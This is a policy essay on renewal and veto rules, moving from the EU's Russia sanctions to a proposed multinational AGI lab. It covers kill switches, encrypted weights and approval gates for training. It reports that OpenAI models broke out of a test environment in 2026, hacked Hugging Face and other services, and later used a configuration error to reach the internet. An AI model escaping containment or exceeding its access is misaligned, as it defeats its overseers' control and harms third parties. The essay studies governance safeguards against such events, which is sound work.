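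Renewing the EU's sanctions on Russia works like renewing a fixed-term agreement with 27 members, though the sanctions are not a treaty. The main economic sanctions last for six months at a time. They are foreign policy decisions under Articles 29 and 31 of the Treaty on European Union, so they lapse unless all 27 governments agree to each renewal.

By mid-2025, the EU had renewed the economic sanctions about twenty times in a row. EU governments do not make these decisions independently. They bargain over many other subjects at once, and a government that blocks a renewal may need the others' support the following month. If the 27 governments did decide independently, each would need to approve each renewal with a probability of about 0.999 to give even a one in two chance of twenty renewals in a row.

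But this bargaining lets one member demand concessions. In January 2025 Hungary withheld its approval until a few days before the deadline, because it was angry that Russian gas no longer reached it through Ukraine. It agreed after the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a statement on energy security. In March Hungary objected to the renewal of a separate list of sanctioned people and companies, and agreed after the EU removed several names.

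These threats mattered more for the roughly 210 billion euros of Russian central bank assets that the EU had blocked since 2022, most of it at Euroclear, a financial depository in Belgium. If the economic sanctions had lapsed, even briefly, Russia could have tried to withdraw the money. The EU could have adopted new trade restrictions a week later, but it probably could not have got the money back. In late 2025 EU governments were also discussing a large loan to Ukraine based on these assets, which would be much riskier if a single government had a chance to release them every six months.

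On 12 December 2025, the EU put Russia's central bank assets under a separate regulation with no six-monthly renewal. It used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets governments adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against. The money now stays blocked until the EU decides to release it, so one member can no longer free it by refusing to renew.

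The legal justification was that sending the money to Russia would help it continue the war, which would do serious economic harm to the EU. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the decision unlawful. His government objected that this was still a foreign policy sanction, and the treaties give every member a veto over those. Article 122 gives severe energy shortages as an example of the difficulties it is meant for, so using it to hold a foreign central bank's reserves looks like a stretch. The European Parliament also has no vote under Article 122.

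The EU had used Article 122 for emergency gas and electricity measures in 2022, but those had end dates. An emergency measure with no fixed end is harder to defend, although a fixed end would have brought back the problem the EU was trying to solve. The economic argument has some merit, since the war had already raised energy prices and defence spending across Europe. Even so, it seems fairly clear that the EU chose Article 122 mainly to avoid the veto.

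Four of the governments that supported the measure (Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta) also declared that it did not commit them to using the Russian assets. A week later, EU leaders failed to agree on a loan based on those assets and decided to borrow 90 billion euros for Ukraine instead. A majority had been enough to keep the assets frozen indefinitely, but governments that accepted the freeze could still reject the loan.

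The EU changed the renewal rule only for the part of the sanctions whose lapse would have been hardest to undo. The other economic sanctions still need unanimous renewal every six months.

### Four tools compared

Governments drafting a new agreement can add any of the four tools below to either basic rule. Each tool reduces one kind of failure and makes another more likely.

| Tool | Failure it cures | Failure it creates |
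|---|---|---|
| Early review | Members discover a disagreement too late to settle it or plan for the end | Years of uncertainty, during which one member can withhold renewal to gain concessions |
| Limited number of rollovers | The agreement lapses by oversight in its early years, or continues indefinitely without a decision | A final date on which the agreement ends unless members act, and which they may have no power to extend |
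| Short bridging extension | The agreement lapses during talks or unfinished paperwork | Repeated short terms that discourage hiring and investment, and less pressure to finish |
| Lower vote for renewal | One member blocks a renewal that most members want | Outvoted members stay bound, or leave, and may dispute the decision |

An early review helps mainly because a government that refuses at first can still agree later. If a reluctant government has a 10 percent chance of changing its mind each year, the chance that it does so at least once over ten yearly reviews is 65 percent. The real figure would be lower if the same leaders stayed in office with the same demands. An early review also gives members time to wind down whatever they cannot save, as ITER's council will have if it fails to agree on an extension in 2036.

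A clause can limit the number of rollovers, so that an agreement might renew automatically twice and then need a decision. In the earlier example with nine members, the agreement would have about a 27 percent chance of surviving all three deadlines if the last one required a unanimous decision, compared with 6 percent if all three did. If the last decision needed only six of the nine members, the chance would be about 69 percent, and most of the remaining risk would come from a member giving notice at one of the first two deadlines. The clause should also let members extend the agreement after the last rollover, which New START did not allow in 2026.

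A bridging extension is most useful when members have nearly finished negotiating, but they have to agree on the extension itself. Two six-month extensions kept the US-China science agreement in force during talks, but it then lapsed. In September 2025 both sides of the dispute over Iran were willing to accept a six-month delay but disagreed about the conditions. Drafters can avoid a second negotiation by making one extension automatic if, for example, a majority declares before the deadline that talks are continuing. That extension could last six months. Drafters should limit the number of extensions, because a member that likes the old terms could otherwise prolong the talks, and no one can plan a long project on a series of six-month terms.

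A lower voting threshold is the only one of the four tools that removes a single member's veto over renewal. It works best when members accept it before they know who will be in the minority. In 2025 Hungary and Slovakia lost a vote on a matter they had expected to be able to veto, and they objected as much to the change of rule as to the result. If the founders of a new organisation want some decisions to need a majority and others unanimity, they should specify which are which in the founding agreement.

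## Which renewal rule suits a joint AI lab

No joint AI lab has yet had to renew its founding agreement. The evidence is a few draft proposals, one European project that has barely begun, and the pauses in AI training during 2026. Little of it compares the two renewal rules directly, so any answer for a lab must be inferred from it and from older agreements.

### What the proposals provide

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a plain-English draft treaty for a lab of this kind. MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more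 companies to develop AGI and agree to restrict frontier training elsewhere.

MacAskill describes the treaty as an interim arrangement. "Definitive arrangements" must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner. If the lab reached AGI in 2031, the deadline would be 2036. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived, so members could argue about the deadline as well as the new terms.

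The draft does not specify what happens if the members miss that deadline, and it has no withdrawal article. MacAskill based much of his design on Intelsat, but he left out its members' right to withdraw and its guarantee that the interim terms would last until permanent ones replaced them.

The interim treaty would probably continue after a missed deadline. It has no expiry date, and treaty law usually gives parties no right to leave an agreement that has no provision on ending it. But a government that disliked the terms could argue that an interim arrangement is no longer binding once the deadline for replacing it has passed. Adding one sentence to the draft would settle the question.

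MacAskill warns that his specifics are almost certainly wrong, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as unfinished research that its authors do not plan to pursue. The gap still matters because it will carry over into anything copied from the draft.

The timing of the talks could also be a problem. In 1964 all sides expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, according to Forethought's study of Intelsat. The United States therefore wanted the interim period to last as long as possible, while the Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position later. With AGI the American lead might grow instead. The talks under MacAskill's deadline would then come when the United States needed its partners less than at the start.

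In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, propose a treaty that would restrict AI development but not create a lab. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

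Article XV of the MIRI draft gives the treaty unlimited duration. A party can withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that period it must either disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment or send them abroad under supervision. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining parties may sabotage its work or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

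The MIRI draft also schedules a review conference every three years under Article XIV, but the conference cannot end or amend the treaty. Amendments need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could stop the limits from being relaxed. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until the danger has passed, possibly for decades, so they avoid an expiry date. Their reasoning could apply to a lab's ban on outside training, but it does not show that the lab itself should be permanent.

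In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a much shorter agreement, with a limit on computing power that would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke does not say what happens if they cannot agree whether to extend or terminate, but an agreement that "should end after 5 years" would presumably lapse.

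Finke also points out two weaknesses of a fixed expiry date. Developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to expand as soon as the limit ends, and every company knows in advance when to lobby.

Other governments might build a joint lab without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that middle powers pool pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, and focus on areas where they do not need to match the leaders' scale. Members of such a lab would share one base model, so if the agreement lapsed, several of them could be left without a modern system of their own.

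France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched a similar project, the European Future AI Initiative, on 2 December 2026, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Their governments are preparing a consortium that will pool public computing power and own the lab, which will be a non-profit company. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

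Private partners have promised the European lab 800 million euros over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering 100 million processor-hours a year for the same period, the equivalent of about 11,400 graphics processors running day and night. They still have to complete their national procedures for joining the consortium, so they have time to settle how it renews. Whatever renewal rule they choose, the five-year promises will work like a fixed term, because in about 2032 the lab could still exist in law but have to find new money and computers.

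### A deadlock among nine founders

MacAskill's voting rules determine who could cause a deadlock. The United States would hold 52 percent of the lab's equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries that had not joined but kept to the limits on training would share 10 percent. New members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

Equity determines votes, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. In the main text, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

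Forethought's list of major decisions includes amending the treaty but not renewing it. If renewal also counted as a major decision, at least six of the nine founders would have to agree. The United States could block it alone, because everyone else together would hold less than half the votes. Any four of the other eight founders could also block it, and if those eight had equal stakes, the four would own only 7.5 percent of the equity.

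| Rule | The United States alone refuses its consent | Four other founders refuse their consent |
|---|---|---|
| The lab ends unless a major decision renews it | The lab lapses | The lab lapses |
| The lab continues unless a major decision ends it | The lab continues | The lab continues |

Suppose the United States and four allies want to close the lab, while Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands want to keep it open. If closure requires a major decision, the four countries that want to keep the lab can block its closure. If renewal requires a major decision, the United States can close the lab by refusing to renew.

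A simple calculation shows how much the default matters. If each founder is equally likely to vote for or against a motion, and we ignore the two-thirds vote requirement, the motion wins the support of the United States and at least five of the other eight founders 18 percent of the time. In the other 82 percent, the motion fails, so the lab lapses under renewal by decision and continues under the reversed rule.

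The four founders would lose their veto under the appendix's rule. How much support the United States would need depends on who else can vote. The draft does not specify whether countries outside the lab vote with their 10 percent, or whether unsold and company-held equity counts towards the total. The table leaves out all equity that carries no votes.

| Who votes | American share of the votes | Could the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
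|---|---|---|
| The nine founders | 78 percent | Yes |
| The founders and countries outside the lab | 67.5 percent | Yes, just |
| The founders and new member countries that have bought all 23 percent | 58 percent | No |
| All of these countries | 52 percent | No |

So in the lab's early years the United States might be able to renew or close it, or amend the treaty, without any other member's support. MacAskill presumably did not intend this, since he wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions. If unsold equity did count, a single founder with an equal share of the 15 percent could block a major decision until non-founders could vote, because the nine founders together hold 67 percent, barely more than two-thirds.

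The founders would also have physical ways to stop the lab. The proposal would put half of the lab's computers in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all nine countries could reach. If the technology allows, the lab would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves, and give each founder a part. At least six founders would have to agree to decrypt them.

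Four founders could therefore withhold their consent to decryption even after losing a vote on renewal. Keeping the lab open by treaty would not by itself make them cooperate. If the treaty lapsed, half the lab's computers would still be on US territory, but the United States could not easily use the encrypted weights. The keys and switches would matter most during a deadlock, so the founders should agree in advance what happens to them if the treaty lapses.

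### Three things that could expire

The lab's founding agreement would do at least three things: impose duties on the members, create an organisation, and set the conditions under which that organisation could train or deploy a more capable system. The agreement could use a different renewal default for each, whereas the options discussed so far would continue or end the lab as a whole.

| Part of the agreement | If it lapses during a deadlock | If it continues during a deadlock |
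|---|---|---|
| Members' duties | Governments may start rival training runs, and protection of the weights may weaken | Members cannot train on their own, even if the lab has stopped |
| The organisation | Ownership of the models and responsibility for security become unclear | Members keep paying for a lab that some no longer want |
| Permission to train or deploy a more capable system | The next system waits | The lab builds a system that its members could not agree to build |

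The case for automatic renewal is strongest for the members' duties. Under MacAskill's draft, a member may train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP only with the lab's approval and under its oversight. If this duty lapsed, even briefly, a government or company could begin a training run that would have been illegal the week before. The members could later backdate an extension, as the United States and China did for their science agreement, but any AI system trained during the lapse would still exist.

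Members would also need to keep protecting the weights after the lab closed or they left it. A thief who copied the weights during a lapse would still have them after renewal. Under Argentina's nuclear agreement, controls on delivered material continue after expiry, and a lab's agreement could include a similar survival clause for weights, keys and secret research. The MIRI draft goes further by requiring a departing state to give up its AI hardware, which few governments would accept from a lab they had joined partly to share its profits.

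The organisation should also continue by default, though for more practical reasons. It would own the models and other intellectual property. If it lapsed, the founders would have to settle who inherited these, who employed the security staff and who ran the data centres. The long-lived research facilities keep their organisations going and approve programmes separately. A joint AI lab has at least as much reason to do the same, because it would still have to guard its existing systems while members argued about the next one.

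Permission to train or deploy a more capable system should need fresh approval every time. Waiting can be harmful, but members can end a wait later, whereas they may be unable to recall a dangerous or stolen system. If wrongly going ahead would do fifty times as much harm as wrongly waiting, waiting is the better default whenever going ahead has more than about a 2 percent chance of being a mistake.

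Under MacAskill's list of major decisions, deploying a model and releasing its weights both need a supermajority. Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could apparently approve one by itself. The members would also have to agree on a "responsible scaling policy" by supermajority. They could use that policy to require approval before training, but the draft doesn't specify its contents.

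Requiring approval only before deployment is too late. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warned that a model could escape control or fall into the wrong hands during training or internal use. In July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported.

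Hastings-Woodhouse proposed safeguards for a project under the US government alone, but they would suit a joint lab. Before each new stage of development, the project would need an affirmative safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the next step is acceptably safe. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. If the board could not agree, the next stage would not begin.

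None of these proposals combines automatic renewal of the duties and the organisation with fresh approval for more capable systems. The combination is an inference from the harm each kind of mistake could do. It has drawbacks, especially if the members keep refusing approval.

### Members bound to a stopped lab

Suppose four founders refuse to approve any new training. They cannot close the lab, but they can stop it from building anything new. Its members still cannot train frontier systems of their own, and MacAskill's draft gives them no way to leave. The other members would be paying for a lab that did little except maintain old systems.

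A stopped lab would still have some value. It could sell access to the models it had already deployed and share the profits among its members, and it would keep existing weights secure. But these benefits would shrink as outside developers produced better systems, and governments that had joined mainly to reach the frontier would have good reason to leave.

States therefore need a way to withdraw from the duties, even if the duties renew automatically. Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty that limits AI, based on how quickly a country outside it could catch up. In the figures Finke uses, the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, while the fastest planned one-gigawatt site would take twelve. The MIRI draft's twelve-month notice period is meant to give inspectors time to remove or disable the departing state's equipment.

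Twelve months' notice looks too long if a rival outside the lab is seven months behind and still training, because the rival could pass the lab's best system before a departing member was free to start again. If the rival has accepted similar limits, twelve months seems reasonable. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

A short notice period would help some members more than others. The United States would already have half the lab's computers on its territory, subject to the kill switches. New Zealand might have to build a data centre first. An easy exit could therefore give the United States a way to put pressure on its partners beyond its voting share.

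The founders could limit this by separating the duties again. A member that left would regain the right to train after its notice period ended, but it would still have to protect the lab's weights and could not take them. A long stoppage could also trigger a compulsory meeting. For example, if the lab had gone twelve months without approval for a new system, members would have to vote on whether to relax the ban on outside training. If that vote failed, the ban would stay and members could still leave.

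### Vetoes and outside competition

Requiring a new decision for each renewal gives members that can block it more chances to demand something in return. The United States could withhold its consent until the lab gave more work to American companies, or four smaller founders could ask for a larger share of the equity. Hungary bargained in a similar way when the EU renewed sanctions. A joint lab might face several such votes within a few years.

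The agreement could give members less opportunity to bargain over renewal by limiting what they vote on. A technical board could judge the safety case against published criteria, and anyone who voted no would have to give written reasons. This would make it harder to attach demands about equity or contracts, though a determined government could still invent a safety objection. Governments might refuse to give experts the final decision, just as Finke expects them to refuse to give a council of experts the power to end a treaty.

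A joint AI lab could copy Intelsat's rule of lowering the required majority after 60 days without agreement when it votes on budgets and security spending. Using the same rule to decide whether to train a more capable system would be a mistake, because members who wanted to proceed could ignore the evidence and wait for the required majority to fall.

Competition from outside is a more serious objection. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A gap of three and a half months, like the last one in the US-China science agreement, would use up half a seven-month lead.

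These estimates describe the whole country's lead, which a joint lab might not have. Forethought expects a joint lab to gain a larger lead by combining its members' resources and funding training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The lab would also offer outside countries money and access to AI if they stopped frontier training. If this worked, the lab could wait several months for approval without losing its lead. If it failed, each refusal would shrink the lab's lead over developers the members did not control.

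Scher and colleagues doubt that any safe plan can depend on such a lead. They think a lab that pauses alone gains little, because others will carry on towards superintelligence. The approval rule would then protect people from the lab's own mistakes but not from anyone else's. The rule is still useful, since a lab with the most computers could cause the largest accident, but the case for it is much stronger if the main outside developers have accepted limits too.

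Finke notes that governments could make the creation of a global AI project a condition for relaxing a treaty on AI limits. The limits would then already bind outside developers when the project began, so waiting for approval would do it less harm. But if a particular state had to take part, it could keep the limits in force by refusing to join, which would bring back the problem of a single veto at an earlier stage.

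### Where maintenance ends

An approval rule also needs a line between running the lab and developing a more capable system. OpenAI had to draw one after the July 2026 attack. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

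By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued because the company needed them to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. It prioritised safety and alignment work when moving to more secure systems.

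In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

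These pauses show that a developer can stop its most advanced work without shutting down. They also show why an agreement cannot simply ban all training and use of AI until members approve. OpenAI needed some training to test its safeguards, and it used AI agents to find weaknesses in its security. A joint lab would need similar exceptions for evaluation, repairs and safety research.

Each exception could also become a loophole. Researchers who do a small run to test a safety method may also learn how to train a stronger model. Finke, writing about limits on computing power, points out that better training data or algorithms can improve a system without a larger run. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training, although enforcing the research restrictions would mean monitoring researchers.

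A model the members have already approved raises the same problem if the lab uses it for AI research. It could help design its successor for months before anyone proposed a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the board set firm limits on such systems' authority and require more human oversight as the systems speed up the research. The founders could add a large increase in automated research to the list of steps that need approval.

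Some work will still be hard to classify. The agreement could list the work that may continue, with limits on computing power and internet access for each kind, and require everything else to wait. A small technical committee could rule on doubtful cases within, say, five working days. This would cause some needless delays, but they would be short, and managers who wanted to go ahead would not be judging their own requests.

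### A fixed date or a training run

If the whole lab had a five-year term, members would have one scheduled chance to stop it in that time. Five years is more than eight times the American lead that Finke assumes. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. A lab that opened in 2027 would not reach its first renewal until 2032, after most of those dates.

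AI systems can change greatly during a fixed term. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1 model scored 2 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that its successor, o3, scored 25 percent a few months later. Both models are now obsolete. Members who had approved a five-year programme after seeing o1 would have agreed to systems quite unlike the one they had examined.

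Approval before each major training run would follow the technology more closely. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies suggest how often approval might be needed. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's framework required new evaluations each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. "Effective compute" is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

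These were thresholds for testing models, not for seeking governments' consent. But suppose the lab used them for approvals, its effective compute grew tenfold each year, and each decision had a 5 percent chance of a serious hold-up. Both figures are only illustrations.

| When members must decide | Decisions in five years | Chance of at least one hold-up |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end of a five-year term | 1 | 5 percent |
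| At each sixfold increase | 6 | 26 percent |
| At each fourfold increase | 8 | 34 percent |
| At each doubling | 16 | 56 percent |

More frequent approval means more hold-ups, but each one does less damage. A hold-up at the end of the five-year term would threaten the organisation and its members' duties, while a hold-up before a training run would delay only the next system. A fourfold or sixfold threshold looks more workable for nine governments than approval at each doubling, though the lab's technical staff could report at each doubling.

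Members would still need some fixed dates. If only large training runs triggered reviews and nobody proposed one, the agreement might never require a review, even while better algorithms made existing systems more capable. Hastings-Woodhouse combines three triggers for reports: a regular schedule such as every quarter, a set increase in effective compute, and the appearance of a specified dangerous capability. The organisation could then renew automatically about every ten years, with an early review to decide whether members should keep funding it.

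Another research note in Forethought's series also proposes using a capability as the trigger. When AI crossed a defined threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and convene other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time to do that. Intelsat's members took about four years to get from their first conference to a permanent agreement, and AI negotiators would also be dealing with a technology that might change between meetings.

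The pauses of 2026 suggest that work can restart quickly, but they happened at one company that could decide for itself when its repairs were good enough. Nine governments might take months to judge the same evidence. A joint lab would need a board that can meet within days, see the test results and approve a restart. Otherwise a rule meant to make members think before each major step could keep them waiting long after the safety problem was fixed.
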